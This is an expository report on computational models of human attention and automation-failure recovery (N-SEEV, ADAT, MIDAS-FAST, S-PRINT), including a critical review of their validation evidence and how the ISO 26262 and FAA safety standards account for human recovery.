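Each term has a weight, and the eyes are more likely to move next to an area with a higher score. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, explain how an analyst puts numbers on the four terms in NASA's MIDAS software, which simulates people at work:

- Salience is how much an event stands out. It runs from 1 for a change that adds no brightness to 4 for a flashing light. A display has no salience unless something is happening on it.
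- Effort is the work of moving the eyes or head. It is the angle to the area divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1.
- Expectancy is how often the operator expects something to change there. The analyst picks none, low, moderate or high, which the software converts to 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1.
- Value is how much the area matters to the operator's tasks.

The analyst calculates an area's value by multiplying the importance of each task by the area's relevance to that task, then adding the results. In Gore and colleagues' example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display is relevant only to holding speed and heading, and its value is 0.08.

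SEEV adds expectancy and value, whereas an expected-value calculation would multiply a probability by a cost. The modeled operator therefore still sometimes looks at an important display when expecting nothing to happen there. The ratings have no units, so an analyst can't use them as costs in a net-value formula.

*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) turns this into a model of noticing by making an event appear somewhere in the workspace while the simulated eyes are moving around. The eyes settle on a new point twice a second. If they don't reach the event within 7.5 seconds, the model counts it as missed. Wickens and colleagues had no strong theoretical reason for this limit and chose it because it fitted the data best.

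Noticing an event takes longer if the eyes happen to be far from it when it appears, so Wickens and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each situation. The predicted miss rate was the share of runs in which the eyes arrived too late. They set the expectancy of the event to 0 for a black swan failure and to 0.2 for a failure that pilots had some reason to expect.

Workload can enter the model in two ways. First, a demanding display can hold the operator's gaze. For example, to represent a display that draws the flight path as a tunnel for the pilot to follow, Wickens and colleagues raised its expectancy and value to the maximum of 1, so the simulated pilot looked out the window less often. Second, the analyst can narrow the simulated pilot's field of view to represent someone absorbed in a problem. The model predicted that pilots flying alone would miss 52% of completely unexpected events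 outside the aircraft when they had to monitor a traffic display, and 83% when they were also dealing with an engine failure.

A miss in this sense is different from a recovery failure. Taking 20 seconds to notice a warning counts as a miss in the model, but the pilot may still have plenty of time to act. When Wickens and colleagues looked at accident reports, they found that the pilots had nearly always noticed the problem eventually.

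### A faint warning that nobody expects

This example uses invented numbers and a much simpler rule than the one in the software. An astronaut is steering the robotic arm when a small warning light comes on, 45 degrees to one side. Her two camera views have scores of 2 and 1. All the weights are 1, and the chance that she looks at the light next is the light's score divided by the sum of all three scores.

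The light has a value of 0.5 and an effort of 45/90, which is also 0.5, so these two terms cancel out. If it is faint, with a salience of 0.1, and she doesn't expect it at all, its score is 0.1. Each look then has a chance of 0.1/3.1, or about 3%, of landing on it. She looks at 15 places in 7.5 seconds, so the chance that she misses the light is

(1 − 0.1/3.1)^15 = 61%.

The other rows of the table change one or two inputs. A bright light has a salience of 0.5, and a light she slightly expects has an expectancy of 0.2.

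| Warning light | Score | Chance per look | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint and unexpected | 0.1 | 3.2% | 61% |
| Faint and slightly expected | 0.3 | 9.1% | 24% |
| Bright and unexpected | 0.5 | 14.3% | 10% |
| Bright and slightly expected | 0.7 | 18.9% | 4% |
| Faint and unexpected, but only 18 degrees away | 0.4 | 11.8% | 15% |

Making the light brighter lowers the miss rate by 51 percentage points if the astronaut doesn't expect it, but by only 20 points if she slightly expects it. In *Great expectations*, Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2013) similarly concluded from experiments that poor visibility does more harm when people don't expect a signal. Moving the faint light closer to the camera views helps almost as much as making it brighter.

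A heavy workload makes misses more likely. If she is so absorbed in steering that each look is half as likely to land on the faint, unexpected light, she misses it 78% of the time. In the full model, effort depends on where she is looking, so the chance of landing on the light changes with every look and the analyst has to run a simulation.

### ADAT: scoring a flight management system

A flight management system helps pilots plan a route and can fly the aircraft along it. It has many modes, and the same pilot action can have different results in different modes. The system can also change mode on its own, and it typically shows the change only as a three- or four-letter code. A pilot who doesn't notice the change may think the automation has failed when it is working as designed.

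ADAT, the Automation Design Advisor Tool, is meant to find such problems before anyone builds the system. The designer copies the layout of the displays and controls into the software and describes how pilots will use them. According to Sebok, Sarter and colleagues (2011), in *The Automation Design Advisor Tool*, the tool then gives scores from 0 to 10, points out likely weaknesses and suggests remedies from published research. It can also compare several designs. It has six modules:

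- Layout checks whether pilots can easily see and reach what they use most.
- Changes predicts whether they will notice when something on a display changes.
- Meaningfulness checks whether they will understand the terms and abbreviations.
- Confusability checks whether they might mistake one term or symbol for another, for example by counting the characters that two terms share.
- Complexity looks at how hard the modes are to understand and predict.
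- Procedures looks at the steps in each task, the prompts and feedback, and whether the order of the steps matches the way air traffic controllers give instructions.

The changes module uses N-SEEV. For each change, the designer enters the display it appears on, its salience, how often it happens, and whether a sound or vibration accompanies it. The designer also enters the phase of flight and how busy the pilot will be. The module then predicts whether the pilot will notice the change, given the time since it occurred. Research on change blindness, people's frequent failure to see changes in front of them, suggests that a person who hasn't noticed a visual change within 5 to 10 seconds will probably miss it. A design loses points if an important change is faint, far from where pilots look, unexpected, or likely to happen when they are busy.

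The complexity module covers what happens after the pilot notices. It penalises a design for having many modes, and for having modes that affect each other, as when one controls speed and another controls altitude. Other penalties apply if a mode change deletes a limit the pilot had set, if something other than the pilot triggers the change, or if some modes are unavailable in certain situations. The last penalty is for poor feedback about what a mode will do to the flight path, and it is smaller for a display that draws the future path than for one that shows a short code. The module adds up the weighted penalties.

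Because the penalties add up, very different designs can get the same score. Suppose, with invented weights, that a system loses 0.1 points for each mode above ten, and 2 points if a mode change can delete an altitude limit. A system with 30 modes that can't delete the limit and a system with ten modes that can would both lose 2 points. The extra modes might mainly make training longer, while the deleted limit could let an aircraft descend too far. A designer can use the scores to decide where to look for trouble, but a system that scores 8 won't necessarily have half as many accidents as one that scores 4.

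### MIDAS-FAST: supervising the robotic arm

MIDAS-FAST simulates events as they unfold. *Automation for Human-Robotic Interaction* (Sebok, Wickens and Gacy, 2011) describes an early version, which connects a simulated operator to a program that NASA uses to train astronauts. The program contains a virtual arm in a room with seven cameras, and the operator can watch three views at a time. The operator sends commands to the arm, sees how it responds, and decides what to do next.

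The tool's user chooses the mission, the obstacles in the room and the operator's level of experience. She also chooses what to automate, how reliable the automation is and how it fails, for example by giving no warning of a hazard or by following the wrong path.

The simulated operator decides how to move the arm, whether to stop it, which control mode to use, and which cameras to watch. Some decisions follow fixed rules, such as switching to slow movement within 1.6 metres of the target. Others depend on how awkward a camera view is. A view is awkward if, for example, the arm seems to move in a different direction from the hand controller. Awkward views have a low value in SEEV, so the simulated operator looks at them less.

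The model predicts complacency from the same terms. An astronaut who steers by hand keeps drifting off the path and correcting, so the display that shows the arm's deviation changes constantly and she looks at it often. When an autopilot moves the arm smoothly, the display hardly changes and she has less reason to expect a failure. Both reduce expectancy, so the simulated astronaut looks at the display less often. Wickens adds that the value of each display changes with the degree of automation. During routine work, the astronaut loses little by looking elsewhere. But if someone has entered the wrong coordinates, this display would show her that the arm is going the wrong way, and the longer she takes to look at it, the more likely a collision becomes.

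An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the arm will hit a table 10 seconds after it starts to go wrong, and the astronaut needs 4 seconds to stop it. That leaves her 6 seconds, enough for 12 looks, to check the right display. If 20% of her looks go to that display when she steers by hand, the chance that she doesn't look at it in time is 0.80^12, or about 7%. If smoother motion halves the share to 10%, the chance rises to 28%. If she also stops expecting failures and the share falls to 5%, the chance rises to 54%.

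This calculation assumes that operators will notice a wrong diagnosis if they look at the relevant information. Most of Manzey and colleagues' students who followed a wrong diagnosis had looked and still missed the error. A model that only tracks eye movements will leave out such errors and may overestimate the operator's performance.

*MIDAS-FAST*, a poster by Sebok, Wickens and colleagues about the finished tool, lists outputs that include the arm's path, the response to an automation failure, workload, situation awareness, and where the operator looked. The tool does not combine these into one result, so the user decides whether the best design is the fastest, the most reliable or the one with the lowest workload.

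### S-PRINT: two jobs at once

S-PRINT is for missions that go much farther from Earth than the space station. Ground staff do much of the work of monitoring the station's air supply, but their messages would reach a distant spacecraft too late. Gore's *Using Empirical Research and Human Performance Modeling to Predict Astronaut Performance* describes the worst case the project considers, in which automation fails after a tired astronaut has had little to do for a long time, and she suddenly has too much to do.

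In the main scenario, she uses the arm to carry a colleague while monitoring the spacecraft's air. If the life-support system develops a fault, a decision aid normally shows her what is wrong and how to repair it. The tool can simulate what happens if the aid also fails.

S-PRINT does this with a discrete event simulation. The analyst divides the work into small tasks, such as planning a move or checking a panel, and specifies what can follow each one. Every task has a range of possible durations, which the developers based on interviews with experts. The program draws a duration for each task at random, and its clock jumps from one event to the next, skipping the time in between. One run might go like this (the times are invented):

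- 0 seconds: the astronaut starts to move the arm.
- 20 seconds: a valve in the life-support system sticks, and the aid gives no advice.
- 46 seconds: she checks the life-support panel and notices the fault.
- 52 seconds: she has stopped the arm and starts to look for the cause.
- 160 seconds: she finds the stuck valve.
- 215 seconds: she finishes the repair.

In this run, she took 26 seconds to detect the fault and 195 seconds to complete the repair. In the next run, she might check the panel sooner, or later because she is in the middle of a delicate move. After many runs, the analyst has a range of repair times and can see how often the slow ones occur.

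Four properties of the automation adjust how well the simulated operator responds to its failure:

- **Degree of automation.** A higher degree makes the response worse.
- **Reliability.** Higher reliability makes the response worse too, through complacency. The user marks each type of failure as expected or unexpected.
- **Salience of the failure.** The operator takes longer to detect a failure that is hard to see.
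- **Type of failure.** The aid may give wrong advice or none at all.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) explains why the type of failure might matter. It links missing advice to complacency, and wrong advice to automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid without checking it properly. An operator can notice a blank space on the screen where advice should be, but plausible wrong advice gives her no such warning.

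Sebok and Wickens combine the four properties into a single measure. *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, by Sebok, Wickens and Sargent, describes a version that adds three equally weighted penalties, for the degree of automation, its reliability, and the absence of any alert when it fails. The total lengthens the operator's tasks.

Suppose finding the stuck valve would normally take 60 seconds, and the aid adds a penalty of 0.4 for being highly automated and another 0.4 for being very reliable. The search then takes 60 × 1.8, or 108 seconds, as in the run above. A blank display adds no third penalty because it is easy to see. If a broken sensor had kept sending believable readings, a further penalty of 0.4 would have raised the time to 132 seconds.

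This method has two weaknesses. The degree of automation is only a ranking, so someone has to choose how large a penalty each step up gets. Adding the penalties also implies that a missing alert does the same harm whether or not the operator expects a failure. But in the warning-light example, poor visibility did much more harm when she did not expect one. N-SEEV can represent this difference in the time she takes to notice the light.

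S-PRINT also includes effects unrelated to the automation's design. An astronaut who has just woken up performs 35% worse than when rested, recovers half of the loss in about 15 minutes and is back to normal after 30. Another model predicts whether an overloaded astronaut will switch tasks, based on how interesting, important, difficult and salient each task is. An analyst could use it to estimate how long she would keep moving the arm before turning to the life-support system.

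In the tool's second scenario, an astronaut has to deal with a fire. The simplest system only sounds an alarm. A more automated one also shows the fire's location on a map, and the most automated one adds a sprinkler. Each system can fail differently, for example by showing the wrong location or not putting out the fire. The user has to choose which failure to simulate, and the result applies only to that failure.

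### From a predicted response to a net value

Sebok and Wickens leave the final weighing of benefits and costs to the designer, citing Sheridan and Parasuraman. They would accept a high degree of automation in a photocopier, for example, because its failures do little harm. If failures are too costly, the designer can automate less, improve the displays to help operators understand what is happening, or let operators experience failures in training. The tools can help predict how well people would respond under these options, but they do not multiply the predictions by the probability and cost of a failure.

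The reliability that a user enters in S-PRINT determines how surprised the simulated operator will be, and does not serve as that probability. The user separately decides whether a failure happens in a run, and can make even a very rare one happen every time. The share of runs that end badly is therefore an estimate of the recovery failure probability, and the designer still has to multiply it by how often the automation really fails.

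To make that estimate from repair times, the designer also needs to know how long the operator has before harm occurs. In an invented example, S-PRINT predicts an average repair time of 3 minutes for a lower degree of automation and 4 minutes for a higher one. Both sets of times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 minute. As in the earlier break-even example, the higher degree gains an extra 3 dollars per task and an unrecovered failure costs 10,000 dollars. The two designs fail equally often, and the cost of a successful recovery is small enough to ignore.

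| Time before harm | Too slow, lower degree | Too slow, higher degree | Higher degree pays if it fails less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 16% | 50% | 1 time in 1,139 |
| 5 minutes | 2.3% | 16% | 1 time in 454 |
| 6 minutes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 1 time in 72 |

With 5 minutes available, the higher degree of automation leads to about seven times as many late repairs. The average repair is fast enough under both designs, so a designer who looked only at the averages would miss the danger. Two extra minutes, perhaps from a larger reserve of air, would make the higher degree worthwhile at a failure rate almost 16 times as high. Engineers who know the life-support system have to estimate the time available, because a model of the operator can't predict it.

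The predicted times themselves also have to be accurate, not just the ranking of the designs. If real astronauts took 30 seconds longer than predicted with both designs, the lower degree would still give the faster repairs. But with 5 minutes available, the break-even failure rate would move from 1 in 454 to about 1 in 807.

The designer also needs a separate prediction for each kind of failure. Suppose the aid gives no advice once in 1,000 tasks, and the operator fails to recover in 5% of those cases. It gives wrong advice once in 5,000 tasks, and she fails to recover in half of those. Missing advice then causes one accident in 20,000 tasks, while wrong advice causes one in 10,000. A designer who simulated only the more common failure would miss two-thirds of the expected loss.

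MIDAS-FAST and S-PRINT can predict how much time and effort a design saves when the automation works, but the designer still has to convert both into one unit. She also has to allow for fading skills, which are not among the four properties S-PRINT uses to adjust the response. On a mission that lasts for years, an estimate made for the first month could therefore be too optimistic for the last month.

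## How well did the models predict what people did?

Published tests of Sebok and Wickens's models mostly check whether people do worse in the conditions where the models predict they will, and the models did well at that. But a designer who wants to put a predicted probability of recovery failure into the net-value formula needs the number itself to be about right, which is a harder test. There is much less evidence on the size of the effects, and some of it suggests that the models overestimate how well people perform.

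Most of the tests used a correlation, r, to compare predictions with results. The correlation is 1 if the points on a plot of results against predictions lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

### Pilots who missed unexpected events

All three tools use N-SEEV to predict whether a person notices a failure. Wickens and colleagues tested it against 25 studies in which pilots in realistic flight simulators encountered an unexpected event, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light. The pilots missed 32% of these events on average. Wickens and colleagues separated completely unexpected events, the first or only surprise in a study, from partly expected ones, which followed an earlier failure. They pooled the results and compared N-SEEV's predictions with the observed miss rates in three pairs of conditions.

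| Comparison | Observed miss rates | Observed difference | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely unexpected or partly expected (events outside the aircraft) | 50% and 23% | 27 points | about 10 points |
| Inside the cockpit or outside (partly expected events) | 41% and 23% | 18 points | about 11 points |
| With or without a tunnel display (completely unexpected events outside) | 55% and 33% | 22 points | about 23 points |

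The last column follows from the slopes that Wickens and colleagues report for each pair. Over all six conditions, the correlation was .73. Every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7. The line on their graph implies that the predictions were only about 2 points too low on average. (The text of the paper gives a different intercept for this line, but errors this small rule it out.)

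This is a respectable result, given how variable human attention is. But the model did worst on the comparison that matters most for black swan failures. It predicted that complete surprise would add about 10 points to the miss rate, but the observed difference was 27. A designer who relied on the prediction would underestimate the harm from surprise by almost two-thirds.

Wickens and colleagues suggest that the studies of completely unexpected events more often used the tunnel display, which keeps pilots' eyes inside the cockpit. Their figures give this some support. Without the tunnel display, pilots missed 33% of completely unexpected events outside, 10 points more than the 23% for partly expected ones and almost exactly what the model predicted. The comparison is rough, because some of the pilots included in the 23% figure may have had the tunnel display too. They also suggest that a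 first failure differs in kind from later ones, and that setting expectancy to zero therefore doesn't fully capture it.

Pilots missed 41% of events inside the cockpit, whether or not they had some reason to expect one. This surprised Wickens and colleagues, who suspect that the two sets of studies differed in other ways. N-SEEV subtracts the same amount for low expectancy wherever an event appears, so it would presumably have predicted more misses for the completely unexpected events. The researchers did not include this comparison in the test, although most signs of an automation failure appear on displays inside the cockpit.

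The six points also contain less information than six independent results would, because the 23% figure appears in two of the comparisons and the 50% figure includes the studies that produced the 55% and 33% figures.

The model was also not tested on entirely new data. Wickens and colleagues had first adjusted it to fit an experiment on changes in an aircraft's mode display, until its correlations with noticing times and miss rates were both above .95. With the same settings, the correlation for the pooled studies was .73. Correlations normally drop like this when a model is applied to data it wasn't fitted to. The .73 may still be slightly too high, because the 7.5-second limit for noticing an event was also the one that gave the best correlation with the pooled miss rates.

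The part of the model that predicts where pilots look during routine flight has stronger support. It explained more than 90% of the variation in how long pilots looked at each area in three studies of light aircraft, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. Pilots have to look in the right place to notice most failures, but they can still miss a failure when they do.

### Three flight management systems

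Sebok and Wickens tested ADAT by having five raters evaluate three flight management systems. Four of the raters had training in human factors, and four had flown aircraft, two of them as commercial pilots. Their scores ranked the systems in the order experts had expected. A commercial system with known problems scored lowest, a newer system that its manufacturer had designed to fix earlier problems scored in the middle, and a design by human factors specialists scored highest.

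Three designs can be ranked in only six orders, so a tool that scored them at random would produce the expected order one time in six. The order was also easy to guess. ADAT penalises the faults that human factors research has found in these systems, and the winning design came from specialists who set out to remove such faults, so failing to rank it first would have cast doubt on the tool.

The test shows that ADAT applies its designers' knowledge consistently, at least when the systems differ greatly, which is useful to an engineer who lacks that knowledge. But nobody measured how pilots using the three systems responded to a failure or an unexpected mode change. The experts and the tool could agree on the order and both be wrong. Their agreement also can't be used to estimate how many more failures pilots would miss with the worst system than with the best.

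### Collisions with the robotic arm

The test of MIDAS-FAST did measure how people responded when the automation failed. In the robotic arm experiment described earlier, Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) varied how much help 36 participants had with steering the arm and with choosing camera views. The results showed the lumberjack effect, and workload fell as the automation moved to later stages. Li and colleagues recommend a medium stage of automation as the best compromise.

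The important trial for the model was the last one, in which the coordinates were wrong. The error was the same for all three ways of steering, because the experimenters also gave the wrong coordinates to the people steering by hand. The experimenters recorded how often the arm hit the table or entered the no-fly zone around it.

*Using Modeling and Simulation to Predict Operator Performance and Automation-Induced Complacency* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2015) reports a correlation of .97 between these results and the model's predictions. The plot Wickens later presented has three points, one each for hand control, the guidance line and the autopilot.

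A correlation of .97 is less impressive when it comes from only three points. Simply numbering the three modes 1, 2 and 3 by degree of automation would give a correlation of at least .87 with the results if people did worse at each step, or did worse at one step and the same at the other. Most of the .97 could therefore come from the lumberjack effect itself, which the researchers already expected. The model may have added something by predicting that the guidance line would do much less harm than the autopilot, but three points are too few to tell how much.

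Each observed collision rate is also uncertain. If the 36 participants were divided equally, each rate comes from 12 people who encountered the wrong coordinates once. If the true collision rate in one mode were 50%, a sample of 12 could easily produce anything from 25% to 75%.

The same plot shows that people did worse than the model predicted. Wickens attributes this to people looking at the right display without paying attention to it. Many of the students in Manzey and colleagues' study seem to have made the same mistake. In the same slides, Wickens concludes that the model accurately predicts how much harm complacency causes. That is hard to reconcile with the plot, unless he means the differences between the modes.

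Part of the gap may arise because the model predicts whether a person looks at the display in time, while the experiment recorded whether the arm entered the danger zone. A person who looks in time may still misread the display or steer the wrong way. Sebok and colleagues label the experimental result as the probability of detecting automation failures, but a collision rate also includes mistakes made after detection. The collision rate is more useful to a designer because it is closer to the recovery failure probability. Since the model leaves out those later mistakes, its output is too low to use as that probability without a correction.

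### Repairing a fault without the aid

In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues describe the experiment that tested S-PRINT. The participants were engineering students and psychology graduate students (the paper gives their number as both 54 and 56). They looked after a simulated life-support system while moving the robotic arm. The life-support display was on the left of three screens, and the arm was on the other two. Some participants were randomly assigned to steer the arm by hand along a guidance line, and others to supervise an autopilot. Both groups had to stop the arm whenever the life-support system needed more than a glance.

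Each participant practiced for two hours and completed seven trials on another day. In each of the first six, a fault such as a leak or a stuck valve appeared after one to three minutes, and a decision aid gave the diagnosis and the repair steps. In the seventh, a box on the screen still showed that there was a fault, but the aid gave no diagnosis or repair steps. Nobody had told the participants that this could happen.

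The aid was either present or missing, and the arm was either on autopilot or under manual control, which gives four conditions. Sebok and Wickens compared the average times in these conditions with the times from their simulation. The correlation was .99 for the time to detect the fault and .88 for the total time to repair it.

The correlation for detection was the strongest in any of these tests, but the last trial was an easy case for detection because the box still displayed a warning about the fault. The experiment did not test how long people take to notice a fault when the warning is missing too. Repair is harder to predict because it depends on what people remember from training, and the correlation for it was lower.

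The experiment also left S-PRINT's account of automation failures mostly untested. The tool's penalty for a failure depends on four properties of the automation that fails, and the experiment varied none of them. The aid had the same degree of automation and reliability for everyone, and it always failed visibly, by giving no advice. The arm's automation varied, but it did not fail. The results can therefore show only whether the total penalty for this one failure was about right, not whether each part of the penalty is the right size or whether the parts should be added together. A designer who uses the tool to choose between degrees of automation relies on those untested parts.

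Sebok and colleagues also say that the validation study gave them an opportunity to improve the model's predictions. An experiment used to improve a model can't also serve as an independent test of it. If the correlations of .99 and .88 come from the improved version, they probably overstate how well it would predict behavior in a new situation, as the earlier drop from .95 to .73 suggests.

The clearest case is the part of S-PRINT that predicts which task an overloaded astronaut will attend to. The original version added a task's priority, interest and salience and subtracted its difficulty, on the theory that people prefer easy tasks. After seeing the results, Wickens and colleagues removed priority and added difficulty instead of subtracting it. The new version's predictions had a correlation of .98 with the share of time people spent looking at the life-support display in eight conditions.

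The change of sign was essential because, with difficulty as a deterrent, the published task ratings imply that people would look at the life-support display less when the arm was on autopilot, and less again when the aid disappeared during a repair. But they looked at it more when the arm was on autopilot, and within that group, the share of time on the display during a repair rose from 73% with the aid to 83% without it. Wickens and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that people choose easy tasks first but find it hard to leave a difficult one once they have started. They drew this explanation from the same data, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it. Some of the inputs were also estimates. Only 11 participants had rated interest and salience separately for monitoring and repair, and the researchers inferred the extra difficulty of working without the aid from another analysis.

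Users can also introduce errors when they enter the inputs. Ten NASA staff volunteered to try an early version of S-PRINT, and one got identical fatigue results for very different conditions. The tool had two menus for sleep histories, and users could easily choose the wrong one. Sebok and colleagues then separated the menus.

### How much the correlations prove

The table gives the chance of getting a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if the predictions were unrelated to the results. The calculation assumes that the points are independent and follow bell curves, which makes the noticing test's result look stronger than it should because that test's conditions overlap.

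| Test | Points | Correlation | Chance if there were no relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' miss rates | 6 | .73 | 10% |
| Robotic arm, failure response | 3 | .97 | 16% |
| Life support, time to detect | 4 | .99 | 1% |
| Life support, time to repair | 4 | .88 | 12% |

Only the detection result passes the usual 5% standard, but these percentages don't mean that the models are probably wrong. The researchers predicted the direction in advance, so it would be fair to halve the percentages, and it would be quite a coincidence for every test to come out positive if the models had no value. However, the calculation uses the number of points, not the number of participants. Testing 360 people on the arm instead of 36 would make each average more precise but would still give only three points.

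Predictions can also correlate highly with what people did and still be far off, because correlation ignores constant errors and errors of scale. For example, a model could overestimate how often people will fail to stop the arm by the same amount in every condition and still correlate perfectly with the observed rates.

| | Predicted failures to recover | Observed failures to recover |
|---|---|---|
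| Hand control | 10% | 30% |
| Guidance line | 15% | 40% |
| Autopilot | 35% | 80% |

Each observed failure rate is double the prediction plus 10 percentage points, so the correlation is exactly 1 even though people fail more than twice as often as predicted in every mode. If moving from the guidance line to the autopilot gains 3 dollars per task and a collision costs 10,000 dollars, the autopilot pays under the predicted rates when the automation fails less than once in 668 tasks. Under the observed rates, it must fail less than once in 1,334. The threshold changes because the doubling also doubles the difference between the two designs' failure rates, while the constant 10 points cancel out.

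Averages also provide little information about the slowest operators, who cause most of the harm when there is a deadline. Suppose the model correctly predicts that repairs average 4 minutes with each of two designs, and the crew has 6 minutes. If the times follow a bell curve, about one repair in 30,000 is too late when the standard deviation is half a minute, compared with about one in 11 when it is a minute and a half. A test that compares only average times would give the same result in both cases.

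One advantage of simulation, according to Sebok and Wickens, is that many runs show how much response times vary. The S-PRINT experiment recorded each person's response to the missing aid, so researchers could compare the spread of actual and simulated times without running anything new. The comparison would still be weak for rare delays, because even if all 54 participants had finished in time, the true share of late repairs could be as high as about 5%.

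Jamieson and Skraaning question whether laboratory results from students apply to complex work, and the same doubt applies to the S-PRINT experiment. Astronauts get hundreds of hours of training on the arm, while the students had about one hour on each task. Astronauts might recover better because they know the equipment, or worse because they have seen the automation work for months. The pooled studies of pilots are stronger on this point, but they come from simulators. Wickens and colleagues had also hoped to use accident reports, but these rarely showed when the pilots first noticed the problem.

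### What a better test would need

Sebok and Wickens argue that it is virtually impossible to fully validate a model that includes chance and predicts many aspects of performance, because no experiment could measure everything it predicts. They do not claim that their own tests settle the matter. They recommend identifying the outputs that matter most to the model's users and testing those in an experiment designed to use the same scenario and measures as the model. An existing experiment can also serve if its conditions are similar enough. Some measures are still hard to match. For example, a model may predict workload from moment to moment, while participants usually rate theirs only occasionally.

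The arm experiment partly meets this reasonable standard, since it measured the response to an unexpected failure in the simulated task. For a designer calculating net value, though, the most important output is the share of people who recover too late. To test that output, researchers would have to compare the predicted and observed shares directly, vary the properties of the automation that fails, and fix the model's settings before seeing the results.

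Until someone does this, a designer can still get some use from the predictions by measuring a few conditions and using the model to estimate the rest. In the invented example, an experiment with only hand control and the autopilot would measure failure rates of 30% and 80%, compared with predicted rates of 10% and 35%. A straight line through those two results converts the 15% predicted for the guidance line into 40%, which matches the actual rate in the example. This works only if the relationship is close to a straight line and enough people take part to measure the two rates well. With 12 people in each group, the corrected figure could be far off.

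All of these tests came from teams that included the tools' developers. In *Minimizing Human Risk*, Gore describes both MIDAS-FAST and S-PRINT as validated, but he worked on the first and oversaw the second for NASA, and his overview adds no new test of either. It also describes the later use of N-SEEV in software that analyses how pilots and astronauts lose their sense of which way is up. The software's developers checked it against data from helicopter pilots who had become disoriented, but they checked the software as a whole and did not separately test how well N-SEEV predicts a missed automation failure. Stronger evidence would come from researchers with no stake in the tools who tested them on a system that wasn't used to build them, and published the predictions before anyone operated it.

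## How do safety standards count on human recovery?

Manufacturers have to certify cars and airliners without a reliable prediction of how often people will recover from an automation failure, so they have to make an assumption about the driver or pilots. Safety standards combine that assumption with how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do, and use them to set a limit on risk or a set of design requirements. They do not calculate the net value of the automation.

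### How well drivers can correct a fault

ISO's *Road vehicles*, better known as ISO 26262, is the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. Engineers list the ways a system could malfunction and the driving situations in which this would be dangerous. They then give each combination three ratings:

- **Severity**, from S0 to S3, is how badly people could be hurt. S3 covers life-threatening and fatal injuries.
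- **Exposure**, from E0 to E4, is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction matters. E4 covers everyday driving.
- **Controllability**, from C0 to C3, is how likely the driver or someone else is to avoid the harm.

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. The system's own failure rate is not one of the ratings, but a higher level requires more work to make dangerous failures unlikely. For example, according to EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work*, engineers have to calculate the probability of hardware failure at levels B, C and D, but not at A.

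Controllability in ISO 26262 corresponds to the recovery failure probability in the net-value formula. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the definition of C2, under which at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. C1 requires at least 99%, and C3 covers anything below 90%. The last column of the table gives the ASIL for a malfunction rated S3 and E4.

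| Class | People who can usually avoid harm | Implied recovery failure probability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone | Close to 0 | None |
| C1 | 99% or more | Up to 1% | B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | 1% to 10% | C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | More than 10% | D |

Automated lane centring steers to keep a car in its lane. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has used the first phase of the standard to analyse a generic system of this kind. A fault could steer the car into oncoming traffic on an ordinary main road, which an engineer might rate S3 and E4. If 95% of drivers could hold the car in its lane, the fault is C2 and the system needs level C. If drivers who have been supervising the system react later than drivers who have been steering, and only 80% of them could correct the fault, the rating changes to C3 and the level to D, although the system and the road are the same.

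If no rating is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. Each step in exposure or controllability represents very roughly a tenfold change in probability, so adding the ratings is roughly equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

The classes are coarse, however. When the share of drivers who fail to recover rises from 5% to 20%, the expected loss from each fault quadruples and the rating rises to C3. A further rise to 60% triples the expected loss but doesn't change the rating. All three aids in Manzey and colleagues' experiment would have been rated C3 by a wide margin if the first wrong action had caused the harm.

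*Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) describes controllability as the critical factor in the rating and says it is unclear how engineers should build the evidence for the class they choose. The consultancy Kugler Maag explains that the definition of controllability refers to average drivers, so engineers first have to define an average driver. A pedestrian's ability to jump out of the way may also count.

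Testing can settle the easier cases. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can control a fault requires 29 randomly chosen drivers, all of whom must succeed. Showing the same for 99% requires 299 drivers and no failures. The test drivers would also have to be as inattentive as drivers on the road. Vasta and Biondi found that people look at the road less in partly automated cars, so a test with alert drivers who expect a fault could put the fault in too low a class.

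### Worse failures must be rarer

Aviation regulators limit how often a failure may happen, depending on how bad its effects are. The current US guidance for airliners, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), divides failure conditions into five classes. The mildest class has no effect on safety and no limit. The limits for the other four are average probabilities per flight hour over the life of all aircraft of a type. The last column shows how many failures each limit would allow in 100 million flight hours, roughly what 1,000 airliners might fly in 30 years.

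| Class | Typical effects | Limit per flight hour | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew or slightly less safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work or less safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous | So much work that the crew cannot be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
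| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 |

These figures are orders of magnitude, and manufacturers don't have to calculate one for minor failures. For a catastrophic failure, the manufacturer must show both that its probability is low and that no single failure can cause it, which in practice means a backup or some other protection.

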